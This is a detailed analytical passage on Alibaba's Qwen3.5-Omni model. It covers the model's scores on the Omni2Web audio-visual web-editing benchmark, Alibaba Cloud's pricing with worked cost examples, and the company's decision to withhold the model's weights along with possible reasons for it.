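*Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for speech and video together, followed in September 2026. It tests whether models can edit an existing web page from a recording in which someone points with the cursor and says things like "move this below that". Nine of the ten authors, including Jin Xu, have ties to Alibaba. The benchmark has 918 recordings in Chinese and English, with a median length of about two minutes. In each recording, the speaker asks for 10 to 20 edits and changes their mind at least once.

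The requests usually depend on the picture. When Han and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the words and the page's code, it identified fewer than half of the intended targets in 77% of the recordings.

The score for an edited page combines four measures, each from 0 to 100:

Score = 0.10 G + 0.50 E + 0.20 N + 0.20 R

G measures whether the model found the right parts of the page, E whether it made the requested edits, N whether it left everything else alone, and R whether it handled the changes of mind. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the results. In a separate task, the models wrote out the requested changes as a list of explicit instructions, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then edited the page from that list.

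| Model | Editing the page directly | Writing out the instructions | DeepSeek's edits from those instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.2 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.4 | 48.9 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 29.6 | 49.1 | 51.1 |

Plus's low score of 29.6 for direct editing still overstates its editing ability, because a model that returned the page unchanged would get full marks for N and score at least 20. Plus earned about half of its points for leaving things unchanged, and scored only 11.9 for making the requested edits. When asked to move an element, it chose the right one and moved it correctly less than 2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on direct editing, which makes it doubtful that audio-visual coding was "a new capability in omnimodal models", as the technical report's abstract calls it.

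But Plus was among the best at working out what the user wanted. It scored highest of all 17 models for writing out the instructions, although its lead over Claude Opus 5 was only 0.2 points and could easily be chance. Claude was also at a disadvantage because it can't take in sound and received a transcript without timings. Han and colleagues added timings to the transcript for GPT-5.6 Sol, which can't take in sound either, and it scored 57.7 on a sample of 300 recordings, well above Plus's 48.4.

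Plus clearly used sound and picture together to understand the requests. With only a transcript, its score for writing out the instructions fell from 49.1 to 28.7. Han and colleagues also shifted the sound by five seconds in the sample of 300, leaving the words unchanged. Plus's score then fell from 48.4 to 34.7, mostly because it chose the wrong parts of the page.

A further experiment separates understanding the request from writing the code. Han and colleagues had Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash edit pages from written instructions, without the recording:

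| What the model worked from | Plus | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct written instructions | 67.4 | 90.5 |
| Instructions it had written out itself | 45.2 | 53.5 |
| The recording | 29.6 | 51.2 |

The scores for written instructions come from the sample of 300, and the scores for the recording come from all 918. The sample seems to be about as hard as the full set, because DeepSeek's edits from Plus's instructions scored nearly the same on both.

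Plus therefore scored about 16 points lower when it had to understand the request and write the code in a single step than when it did the two in turn. Gemini scored about 2 points lower. This suggests that Plus has both skills but combines them poorly, which fits the claim that the team didn't train the combination much. The gap also counts against the idea that joint training produced a strong new ability. The lack of a thinking mode may explain some of the loss, because writing out the instructions first gives Plus a chance to work through the request.

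Developers can get better results by asking Plus for written instructions and giving them to a stronger coding model. In this test, that raised the score from 29.6 to 51.1.

Alibaba's next model did much better at direct editing, scoring 56.7 according to *Qwen3.8-Omni*, almost level with Gemini 3.8 Flash's 57.0. The Qwen team had trained it on coding and agent tasks across text, vision and video with sound, and in environments where it could run code. Its real-time version, which doesn't think before answering, scored 45.1, so the thinking mode probably explains only part of the gain. The successor is also better at coding in general, scoring 92.6 on LiveCodeBench v6.

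Direct training helped in the *Video2Code* experiments. The researchers trained GLM-4.6V, an open model, on 12,000 screen recordings paired with code and taught it to look again at the moments when the user clicked or typed. Its functionality score on real web pages rose from 29.9 to 62.0.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The Qwen team could test whether the ability appears without direct training by training two versions of a model that differ only in their data. One would get the full training set. For the other, the team would replace every example in which sound or video leads to code, including narrated programming lessons and spoken coding questions, with the same amount of other material. If the filtered version could still code from speech and video, the ability would be emergent in the sense that nobody trained it, even by accident. If the filtered version failed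 but still coded well from typed requests, the ability probably came from the replaced examples.

Repeating this at four or five model sizes would test the other sense of emergence. The tasks should be new ones rather than Snake, each in typed, spoken and filmed versions. Scoring how many parts of each program work would keep gradual progress from looking like a jump. If small models could write the program from a typed request but got almost nothing right from the filmed one, and larger models could suddenly do both, that would be good evidence that the ability depends on size.

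The models could be much smaller than Plus, at least at first. The team did similar work for Qwen3-Omni when it tested the effect of adding sound. Searching the existing training data would take even fewer resources, as would testing Flash, Light and saved copies of Plus from each stage of training. If the ability first appeared after the model had learned from the coding specialists, for example, the larger scale of joint pretraining could not fully explain it.

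## What the model costs and where it can be used

People can try Qwen3.5-Omni in Qwen Chat or in the demos on Hugging Face and ModelScope. Developers can build it into their own software by paying for access through Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's service for AI models. Model Studio charges separately for its file-based interface, which takes complete recordings, and its real-time interface.

Both interfaces run only from Beijing and Singapore. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model list*, as of April 2026 the company stored and processed data in mainland China for customers who chose Beijing. For those who chose Singapore, it stored the data there but could run the model anywhere outside mainland China.

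Alibaba Cloud's paid service reserves 65,536 of the context window's 262,144 tokens for the answer, which leaves 196,608 for input. At the billing rate of 7 tokens a second, that is 7.8 hours of audio, so the advertised ten hours wouldn't fit even without the three-hour limit on audio files. The input limit may also explain why Alibaba Cloud accepts only one hour of video, since a two-hour widescreen film would take about 207,000 tokens by its formula.

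### Demos without weights

Hugging Face hosts downloadable model files and small web applications called Spaces. A Space can run a model on Hugging Face's computers or send the visitor's question to a company's own servers and display the reply. The page looks much the same either way, but in the second case the Space contains only the code for the web page, so nobody can download the model from it. The Qwen3.5-Omni demos presumably work this way, since Alibaba hasn't published the weights.

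Some websites nevertheless reported that the weights were available. In *Qwen3.5-Omni API Pricing, Limits, and Deployment Options (2026)*, a post on the AI company WaveSpeed's blog, Dora (2026) called Light "the open-weight tier" and explained how to run Plus on a single 80-gigabyte processor. But a developer who followed those instructions would get a working copy of the previous model, Qwen3-Omni. The size the post gives for Plus, 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active, is also Qwen3-Omni's. If Plus is about as large as the open Qwen3.5 model, whose download takes up 807 gigabytes, it would be far too large for that processor.

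### Was Light ever on sale?

Two days after the launch, Alibaba Cloud's model list included Plus and Flash but not Light, the smallest variant. As of late November 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* also omits Light, although it still lists the older Qwen3-Omni-Flash.

There is therefore no evidence that Alibaba ever sold Light, and no known price for it. Alibaba may have sold it briefly between April and November, but it more likely announced Light and never released it.

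### Prices at launch

At first, Alibaba offered the file-based versions of Plus and Flash for free, apart from fees for tools such as web search. On 1 April, Alibaba Cloud described both as "in preview" and the free pricing as temporary, but didn't say when it would end.

Launch coverage included prices, but some of it probably gave the wrong currency. An English translation on the Chinese business site 36Kr lists $0.80 per million tokens for text, images and video, and $4.96 for audio. These are almost certainly yuan prices for Beijing. Alibaba Cloud charges exactly 0.8 yuan there for input to Qwen3.5-Plus, the related vision-language model, for requests of up to 128,000 tokens. Dataconomy lists Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus at $0.40 for input, half the supposed dollar price. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by Alibaba Cloud's April list, the 36Kr prices are roughly $0.11 and $0.71.

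Dataconomy lists output from Plus at $4.80 per million tokens. *Qwen3.5 Omni Flash*, a May entry in Design for Online's model directory, lists Flash at $0.10 for input and $0.80 for output. Both sites are secondary sources, but their prices fit a pattern. Each variant's input price equals Alibaba's April input price in Singapore for the Qwen3.5 model of the same name, and its output price is exactly double that model's output price.

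If those early prices are right, the model later became much more expensive. The reseller EmpirioLabs's product page, *Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus*, lists Plus from Singapore at $1.40 for text input and $8.30 for text output. These prices match Alibaba Cloud's November prices in yuan, so input has risen 3.5-fold and output 1.7-fold. In Beijing, text input for Plus now costs 7 yuan, almost nine times the 0.8 yuan reported in the launch coverage.

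According to CnTechPost's launch report, *Alibaba unveils upgraded AI with video coding, voice cloning* (2026), Alibaba Cloud planned to raise its AI computing prices by up to 34% on 18 April because of supply problems and growing demand. That increase would explain only a small part of the price difference. The early prices may have been an introductory offer.

### Current prices

These are Alibaba Cloud's prices in late November 2026, in yuan per million tokens:

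| Variant and interface | Region | Text, image or video input | Audio input | Text output | Speech output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plus, file-based | Beijing | 7.00 | 53.00 | 40.00 | 213.00 |
| Plus, file-based | Singapore | 10.49 | 82.44 | 62.20 | 329.74 |
| Flash, file-based | Beijing | 2.20 | 18.00 | 13.30 | 72.00 |
| Flash, file-based | Singapore | 3.00 | 22.48 | 16.49 | 89.18 |
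| Plus, real-time | Beijing | 10.00 | 80.00 | 60.00 | 300.00 |
| Plus, real-time | Singapore | 15.74 | 123.65 | 92.93 | 464.64 |
| Flash, real-time | Beijing | 3.30 | 27.00 | 20.00 | 107.00 |
| Flash, real-time | Singapore | 4.12 | 33.72 | 24.73 | 132.65 |

Plus costs about three times as much as Flash in Beijing and slightly more than three times as much in Singapore. The real-time interface usually adds 40% to 50% to the price. Singapore prices are at least 50% higher than Beijing prices for Plus, but usually about 25% higher for Flash.

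An audio token costs about eight times as much as a text token. The audio encoder adds some work, but the Thinker then processes audio and text tokens in the same way. The standard version of the successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, has a single input price for text, images, video and sound, which suggests that computing costs weren't the main reason for Qwen3.5-Omni's higher price for audio.

The November price list has no higher per-token rates for long requests to Qwen3.5-Omni, contrary to Dora's warning that such requests cost more per token and that splitting a recording might save money. Some of Alibaba's text models do have higher rates for long requests.

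New customers in Beijing get 1 million free tokens for Plus, but none for Flash. Qwen limits the real-time version of Flash to 60 requests and 100,000 tokens a minute.

### Two worked examples

To estimate a bill, a developer first converts seconds to tokens. Alibaba Cloud counts 7 tokens for each second of sound the model hears and 12.5 for each second it speaks:

cost = seconds × tokens per second × price per million tokens / 1,000,000

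The first example is a one-hour meeting that Plus transcribes through the file-based interface in Beijing. At 7 tokens a second, the recording takes 25,200 tokens, which cost 1.34 yuan at 53 yuan per million. If people talk the whole time at about 3.5 text tokens a second, the transcript has 12,600 tokens and costs another 0.50 yuan. The written instruction adds less than a thousandth of a yuan.

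The total is 1.84 yuan (about 26 US cents), 73% of it for audio input. In Singapore, the same job costs about 38 cents at EmpirioLabs's dollar prices. The free quota in Beijing would cover about 26 such meetings if both input and output count towards it.

The second example is a ten-minute conversation about the boiler through the real-time interface, with the tenant and Plus each speaking for five minutes. The tenant's speech takes 300 × 7 = 2,100 tokens and costs 0.17 yuan. Plus's speech takes 300 × 12.5 = 3,750 tokens and costs 1.13 yuan. Alibaba Cloud doesn't charge for the text that accompanies the speech, so the total is 1.29 yuan.

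Here the model's speech makes up 87% of the bill. A second of speech output costs 6.7 times as much as a second of audio input, because it uses almost twice as many tokens and each token costs 3.75 times as much.

The table gives the results in yuan for both variants and regions, with small differences due to rounding:

| Variant and region | Meeting: audio input | Meeting: transcript | Meeting: total | Conversation: audio input | Conversation: speech output | Conversation: total |
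| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plus, Beijing | 1.34 | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.17 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Plus, Singapore | 2.08 | 0.78 | 2.86 | 0.26 | 1.74 | 2.00 |
| Flash, Beijing | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Flash, Singapore | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

A real conversation could cost more, because the model needs the earlier conversation to answer each new remark, and the calculation assumes that Alibaba Cloud charges for the tenant's words only once. If it charges for them again at every turn, a conversation of ten exchanges, with each side speaking for 30 seconds in each, would use 210 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,550 tokens of audio input instead of 2,100. The cost of that input in Beijing would rise from 0.17 to 0.92 yuan. With twenty exchanges of half that length, it would be 1.76 yuan, more than the cost of the model's speech.

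If the tenant's phone also sends one 720p picture every five seconds, the 120 pictures sent in ten minutes add about 108,000 tokens and 1.08 yuan to the cost, nearly as much as all the model's spoken replies. This estimate also assumes that Alibaba Cloud charges for each picture only once.

### The successor's price cut

Alibaba announced lower prices when it released Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash on 18 September 2026. The price per hour fell by more than 98% for audio input and by more than 93% for video with sound, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026), an article on the technology site of the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix.

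The November price list supports both figures, provided that the comparison is with Plus. In Beijing, the standard version of the successor costs 0.8 yuan per million input tokens of any kind. For video, the calculation uses 156,672 picture tokens and 25,200 audio tokens per hour, the amounts for a widescreen video:

| Input, Beijing | Plus | Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Cut from Plus | Cut from the older Flash |
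| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hour of audio | 1.34 yuan | 0.45 yuan | 0.02 yuan | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| One hour of video with sound | 2.43 yuan | 0.80 yuan | 0.15 yuan | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Customers who were already using the older Flash therefore save less than Alibaba's figures suggest, though still a lot.

Output is cheaper too, at 2.7 yuan per million tokens compared with 40 for Plus. Transcribing the one-hour meeting would cost about 0.05 yuan instead of 1.84, with the transcript costing more than the audio input. The successor's thinking mode, which is on by default, would add to that cost because Alibaba Cloud charges for thinking as output. In Alibaba Cloud's example, summarising a recording of about 16 seconds took 469 output tokens, 416 of them for thinking. Even if thinking used ten times as many tokens as the transcript, transcribing the meeting would cost about 0.39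 yuan.

The standard version doesn't produce speech, so the advertised cuts don't apply to spoken replies. The real-time version does, and in Beijing it apparently costs 6 yuan per million tokens for audio input and 12 for speech output. Alibaba also charges for the accompanying text. If the real-time version uses as many tokens per second as Qwen3.5-Omni, the ten-minute conversation would cost about 0.06 yuan, a twentieth of the price with Plus.

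The successor has replaced Qwen3.5-Omni for most purposes because of its low prices and better scores on most tests. Alibaba Cloud now recommends the newer model for analysing recordings and videos, writing meeting summaries and subtitles, and holding live conversations. The standard version is also available in Hong Kong, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia.

Qwen3.5-Omni remains Alibaba Cloud's choice for spoken replies to uploaded files, including replies in a cloned voice. It is also the choice for spoken translations of those files if the customer needs web search or wants to supply specialist terms. For live conversation with a cloned voice, customers can use either Qwen3.5-Omni or its successor.

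## What open weights are, and how far Alibaba broke with its earlier releases

Alibaba hasn't published the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni, so customers can use the model only on Alibaba's servers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an answer.

A model has open weights if its developer publishes its weights as files that anyone can download and run. The developer may still keep the training data and training code secret. A licence sets out what people may do with the files. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-Omni has the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people change the model and sell products built on it. Other open weights come with different terms, such as the custom licence Alibaba wrote for a later model, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

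Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. The technology journalist Gareth Halfacree points out in *Alibaba Cloud Releases the "Open" Qwen3-Omni* that Qwen3-Omni doesn't meet it, because Alibaba didn't provide everything needed to build the model from scratch. Many people use the term more loosely, and KDnuggets' *5 Open Source Omni AI Models* includes Qwen3-Omni. The difference matters to someone who wants to check whether the training data contained a benchmark's questions, because the weights alone wouldn't settle it without the data.

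A technical report explains how a model works but doesn't let anyone run it. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes the audio encoder and the ARIA rule in some detail but omits the number of layers and experts. Even with a complete description, a competitor would need similar training data and a lot of computing power to produce an equivalent model. An API lets customers run the model but not look inside it.

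These four omnimodal models show the range:

| Model | Technical report | Weights | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3-Omni | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Yes | Yes | Part of it |
| MiniMind-O | Yes | Yes | The main datasets |

The last is a tiny model with about 0.1 billion parameters, which Gong (2026) released with its code and described in *MiniMind-O Technical Report*. Its sound and image encoders come from other projects, so even for this model the published training data doesn't cover every part.

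### The record up to March 2026

OODA Loop's *Alibaba’s New Multimodal AI Model is Not Open-Source*, a news brief, describes the closed release as a sign of a possible change in strategy, after years in which Alibaba had focused heavily on open models. The record is more mixed:

| Model | Released | Weights | Licence for the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | March 2025 | Published | Apache 2.0 |
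| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | September 2025 | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | September 2025 | Not published | None |
| Qwen3-TTS-Flash (speech) | September 2025 | Not published | None |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B (vision) | September 2025 | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (text) | September 2025 | Not published | None |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash, updated | December 2025 | Not published | None |
| Qwen3.5, eight sizes (vision) | From February 2026 | Published | Apache 2.0 |
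| Qwen3.5-Plus (vision) | February 2026 | Hosted version of an open model | None of its own |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | March 2026 | Not published | None |

Alibaba had long kept its largest models closed. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* notes that the weights of Qwen3-Max and Alibaba's other Max models were unavailable, unlike those of most Qwen models. The company also kept some speech technology closed, including Qwen3-TTS-Flash, which only generates speech. Alibaba released it within a day of the open Qwen3-Omni, but Willison reported that developers could use it only through an API.

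Qwen3.5-Plus is a weaker precedent for withholding weights than Qwen3-Max, because anyone can download its underlying model. The Qwen researcher Junyang Lin, quoted by Willison, says the hosted version adds a longer context window and built-in tools. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5-Omni have no open version.

The closest precedent is Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which Alibaba sold through its API alongside the open Qwen3-Omni. When Alibaba updated Flash in December 2025, it put a Hugging Face link at the top of the announcement. Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News followed the link but found only the open models from September. One user said that such announcements often go out before the weights are uploaded. There is no sign that Alibaba ever published the weights of the December version.

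Alibaba therefore broke with its earlier practice in the Omni line, not across the whole Qwen family. In both earlier Omni generations, it had published the weights of at least one model that could take in sound and speak, but it published none for Qwen3.5-Omni. The change was gradual, because the improved version of Qwen3-Omni had been available only through the API since December.

### First reactions, and whether the weights have appeared since

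Some early observers left open the possibility that Alibaba would publish the weights later. The Decoder wrote that the company hadn't published them or named a licence "yet", and a Hugging Face employee wrote that they were not released "( yet?)". That uncertainty was reasonable, given Alibaba's two earlier Omni releases and the habit of uploading weights after an announcement.

Like Dora's post, two others wrongly reported that weights were already available. AI Productivity's *Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni Processes Text, Audio, Images, and Video in One Model* described the weights as open source on Hugging Face. WaveSpeedAI's *Qwen3.5-Omni vs GPT-4o vs Gemini 2.5 Pro* presented self-hosting as the model's clearest advantage. A company choosing a model for confidential recordings could have planned a project around this error.

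There is no sign that Alibaba had published weights for any variant by early December 2026. Han and colleagues classed Plus as closed in September. The model directory LLM Reference listed Flash's weights as not released in an entry last updated in October, and Xin and colleagues still classed Flash as proprietary in November. Alibaba has continued to publish other models, though the newest, Qwen4-35B-A3B, accepts text, images and video but not sound, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

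### What people lose without the weights

Suppose privacy rules forbid a clinic to send recordings of its consultations to another company. The clinic can still transcribe them with Qwen3-Omni, which it can run on its own computers, but to use Qwen3.5-Omni it would have to send every recording to Alibaba.

Running a model privately takes expensive hardware. Qwen says Qwen3-Omni needs a theoretical minimum of 79 gigabytes of graphics memory for a 15-second video and 145 gigabytes for a two-minute one, or about 0.6 gigabytes for each extra second. A clinic that wants only transcripts can switch off the Talker, which saves about 10 gigabytes. Audio alone also takes far fewer tokens than video.

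Plus would probably need much more memory. If it were the size of the open Qwen3.5 model, it would fill at least eleven 80-gigabyte processors before it processed any recording. Willison lists compressed copies of the Qwen3.5 model ranging from 94 to 462 gigabytes, though heavy compression usually reduces accuracy. Publishing Plus would therefore have helped hospitals, universities and companies with their own servers more than people with a single computer. Flash might have been more practical, but its size is unknown.

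Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as recordings in one dialect with correct transcripts. Because this changes the weights, customers can fine-tune a closed model only if the provider offers it as a service.

Alibaba has shown how much an open model can improve on a dialect. In an experiment reported by 凤凰网科技, it gave Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash the task of improving a small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, at recognising Sichuanese. Within 12 hours, the character error rate fell from 25.79% to 15.30%, a cut of about two fifths. The small model still got one character in six or seven wrong, but a local broadcaster with a large archive of transcribed programmes could train it further. If Qwen3.5-Omni, whose weights are unpublished, misunderstands the same speakers, the broadcaster can reword its instructions or correct the transcripts afterwards.

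Rahman's experiment with reversed video frames required control over the position numbers inside the model. Researchers can set those numbers in the open Qwen3-VL, but the API for Qwen3.5-Omni only lets them submit a video and receive an answer, so nobody outside Alibaba can run the same test on it. Outside researchers also can't check whether the fear in the tenant's voice is preserved in the representations that the Thinker passes to the Talker.

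Without published weights, even basic facts such as a model's size are hard to establish. One Hacker News user could list the size of every part of the open Qwen3-Omni, but users couldn't agree on the total for the December version of Flash, which they could have checked in minutes if they had been able to download it. One user first put the total at 30 billion parameters, but later guessed that Flash was a version of a 235-billion-parameter model. Another doubted the lower figure because Alibaba reported higher scores for Flash than for that larger model. The user who had listed the parts maintained that Flash was the same size as Qwen3-Omni and had only had extra training.

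A researcher who tested `qwen3-omni-flash` in December 2025 and ran the same program again in February would probably have been using a different model under the same name. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Update Notice for Qwen3-Omni-Flash and Qwen3-Omni-Flash-Realtime Models*, Alibaba planned to start replacing the September version with the December one on 5 January 2026, at the same price.

The two versions differ enough to distort a comparison between runs. Qwen (2025) reported that the new one scored 9.3 points higher on the programming test LiveCodeBench v6, 5.6 higher on the logic test ZebraLogic and 3.2 higher on VoiceBench. A researcher who ran a prompt on the old version and a reworded prompt on the new one might have credited the rewording with the improvement.

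Customers could avoid this by requesting the September version by its dated name, but only while somebody keeps that version running. Puter's page *Qwen3-Omni Flash (2025-12-01)* already lists the December version as no longer available, though this applies to Puter's platform, not Alibaba's.

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's score on Qualcomm IVD fell by about three points between April and September, and outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba changed the model, the test settings or neither. With a saved copy of the weights, they could run the test several times and see how much the score varies.

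### What Alibaba keeps

Alibaba can intervene when customers misuse a model that runs on its servers. This matters more for Qwen3.5-Omni than for its predecessor, because the open Qwen3-Omni comes with three preset voices, while the new model can copy a voice from a short recording. Alibaba can reject a recording, delete a cloned voice or close an account. If it published the full model, users could remove any checks and clone voices without leaving a record at Alibaba.

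This control protects people only if Alibaba uses it, and the company doesn't require proof that a speaker has agreed to have their voice cloned. Withholding Qwen3.5-Omni's weights also doesn't stop people from cloning voices with other models, since even the tiny MiniMind-O can take its voice from a reference recording.

Alibaba could also have published only part of the model. Of the three downloadable versions of Qwen3-Omni, two contain the Thinker without the Talker. A similar release of Qwen3.5-Omni would have let the clinic transcribe its recordings and the broadcaster train the model on Sichuanese, without giving either a tool for cloning voices. Alibaba would still have given up control over other uses of the Thinker, such as searching large numbers of recorded telephone calls.

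A provider can also correct a hosted model for everyone at once. Qwen said its December update fixed a fault that made the earlier version unreliable at keeping to the right language. Customers who used the general name were due to get the correction automatically in January, though the same replacement ruined the researcher's comparison. People who had downloaded the open September model would have to train the fault away themselves.

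A closed model is also much easier to withdraw. Alibaba can switch off Qwen3.5-Omni at any time. If somebody found a dangerous ability in Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba could delete its own download pages, but copies would remain on other people's computers, and Alibaba could not revoke the Apache 2.0 licence.

### Open models that people can use instead

The closest replacement is still Qwen3-Omni, which accepts the same kinds of input and can speak. It handles far fewer languages and much shorter recordings, but it beat Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash in Xin and colleagues' test of spoken requests.

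At first, people who downloaded Qwen3-Omni had trouble getting it to speak at a useful speed. Qwen recommended the program vLLM, but its server mode supported only the Thinker. In December 2025, a Hacker News user complained that the one program that ran the whole model was "extremely slow". The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes software that solves much of this problem. It runs the Thinker, the Talker and the sound decoder as separate stages and passes output between them in small pieces, so the voice can start before the text is complete. The software also runs MiniCPM-o 4.5, the small open model that listens while it speaks, and works with processors from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

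For written answers about video, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 may be a better choice than Qwen3.5-Omni, since it beat Plus in EvaOmni. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni also answers in text. Nvidia trained it on recordings of up to 20 minutes, although its context window can hold more than five hours of sound. Developers can download it at three levels of numerical precision, trading some accuracy for lower memory use. Nvidia used Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba's earlier open model, to describe many of the recordings and video clips in its training data.

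Smaller open models are easier to run but worse at staying quiet when they should. None of the models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that Xin and colleagues tested stayed silent in more than 22.1% of the clips that called for silence.

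## Why Alibaba kept the weights: the explanations compared

Alibaba has apparently never publicly explained why it withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni. Journalists and unnamed insiders point to a push for revenue and a change of leadership. The model's size and the risk of voice cloning are also possible reasons.

### What Alibaba has said

Alibaba's public statements became less enthusiastic about open models over eight months. In August 2025, Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said the Qwen family had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing", according to the Shanghai government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). He was exaggerating, since Alibaba already kept its Max models closed.

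In February 2026, chairman Joe Tsai said that Alibaba makes money from the models it gives away because people pay to train and run their models on its cloud (Alibaba, *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, 2026).

The next earnings call was on 19 March, eleven days before Qwen3.5-Omni launched. Chief executive Eddie Wu set a target of more than $100 billion in cloud and AI revenue from outside customers within five years, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*. He expected paid access to models to become the cloud division's largest product by revenue. In the prepared remarks, open source came up only when the finance chief mentioned that Qwen had passed a billion downloads. Kevin Xu wrote in his technology newsletter that this "sounded more like an obituary than a strategic commitment" (*"Death" of Qwen and the "Hundred Claws War"*, 2026).

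Alibaba came closest to stating a policy on 2 April, when it released Qwen3.6-Plus, another closed model. Alibaba Cloud (2026) promised to support open-source developers with "selected Qwen3.6 models in developer-friendly sizes", but gave no reason for keeping the others closed. Later that month, Alibaba declined to comment for the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*. 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026) transcribes Wu's prepared remarks on the November earnings call, which cover the new flagship and AI revenue but not open models.

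### A turn to cloud revenue

The news site The Information linked the closed release to revenue at the time. In OODA Loop's summary, Alibaba wanted to earn more from business customers who would pay for the model. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. If Alibaba publishes a model's weights, customers can run the model themselves, and other cloud companies can sell access to it.
2. Some of those customers would otherwise have paid Alibaba for access.
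3. Alibaba would lose more from their departure than it would gain from wider use of the model.
4. By March 2026, Alibaba's management cared more about revenue from models than about how widely people used them.

Good evidence supports the fourth premise. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the Financial Times that the Qwen team had been too focused on rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Alibaba was also spending heavily. The part of its accounts that includes the Qwen models and app, along with several unrelated businesses, lost 9.8 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2025 and 21.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Management attributed the losses mainly to investment in technology.

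Executives also gave some support for the second premise on the May earnings call, which 業績會第一現場 transcribed in *阿里巴巴2026財年Q4業績直播(即時傳譯)*. They said most of the revenue from models and AI software came from paid access to models, and most of that came from Alibaba's own models, including its speech and video models.

Tsai's account of how open models make money is a serious objection to the third premise. A clinic that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers pays Alibaba nothing, but one that rents Alibaba's servers to run it is still a customer. Suppose D customers would stop paying for access if the weights were public, and each brings in a profit of m. Suppose also that N customers would rent Alibaba's servers to run the open model, at a profit of h each. Withholding the weights is then more profitable only if:

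D × m > N × h

If a customer who pays for access to the model is three times as profitable as one who rents servers, publishing the weights increases profit when it brings in more than three server customers for every access customer lost.

Nobody outside Alibaba has these numbers for Qwen3.5-Omni, and the evidence about its AI business in general is mixed. In April, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue by renting out processors, while model access was a small business with low margins. In May, an Alibaba executive said that model access naturally has higher gross margins than renting out infrastructure, and that customers were accepting price increases. Management expected annualised revenue from models and AI software to pass 30 billion yuan by the end of the year. The case for withholding the weights therefore depends more on what Alibaba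 expected to earn than on what it was earning in March.

The same executive said demand exceeded supply and customers were waiting for access. The shortage weakens the argument in the short run, because Alibaba loses nothing when a customer it can't serve runs the model elsewhere. But it also lets a seller raise prices, which is harder when other companies offer the same model.

Wu's remarks in November suggest another commercial motive. He said that apps built on the same model are easy to replace, and that an app without a distinctive and stronger model may struggle to keep its users (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*). By this reasoning, publishing Qwen3.5-Omni would have let competitors build voice assistants as good as Alibaba's. However, Wu was speaking generally, and almost eight months after the launch.

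### A model too large to run

If Plus is about as large as the open Qwen3.5 model, few people could run it at home. Publishing also takes work, since developers need documentation and compatible software. Alibaba might have decided that too few people would benefit.

But Alibaba published the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 16 February, six weeks before it withheld Qwen3.5-Omni. In August it published a version of Qwen3.8-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters, six times as many. According to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, the full version needs at least two servers with the latest Nvidia or AMD processors.

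Size also doesn't explain why Alibaba withheld the smaller variants. Flash is probably much easier to run than Plus, and Light, the smallest of the three, would have been the obvious one to publish. Alibaba may never have finished Light, but it did finish Flash.

The promise of "developer-friendly sizes" does show that size affects which models Alibaba releases openly, probably because smaller models are usually less capable. Releasing their weights attracts developers without offering a free substitute for the best paid models.

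### Junyang Lin's departure and the reorganisation

Junyang Lin, Qwen's technical lead, resigned in early March 2026. The Financial Times describes him as a leading proponent of the team's open-source approach. Hui Binyuan, who worked on coding, also left. Caixin Global (2026) describes a damaging loss of top engineers and reports that on 16 March Alibaba combined its model research and AI applications in a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub. Wu heads the group, and Zhou Jingren, formerly chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, took charge of the AI division. An insider expected Zhou to align the models with the company's cloud and revenue goals.

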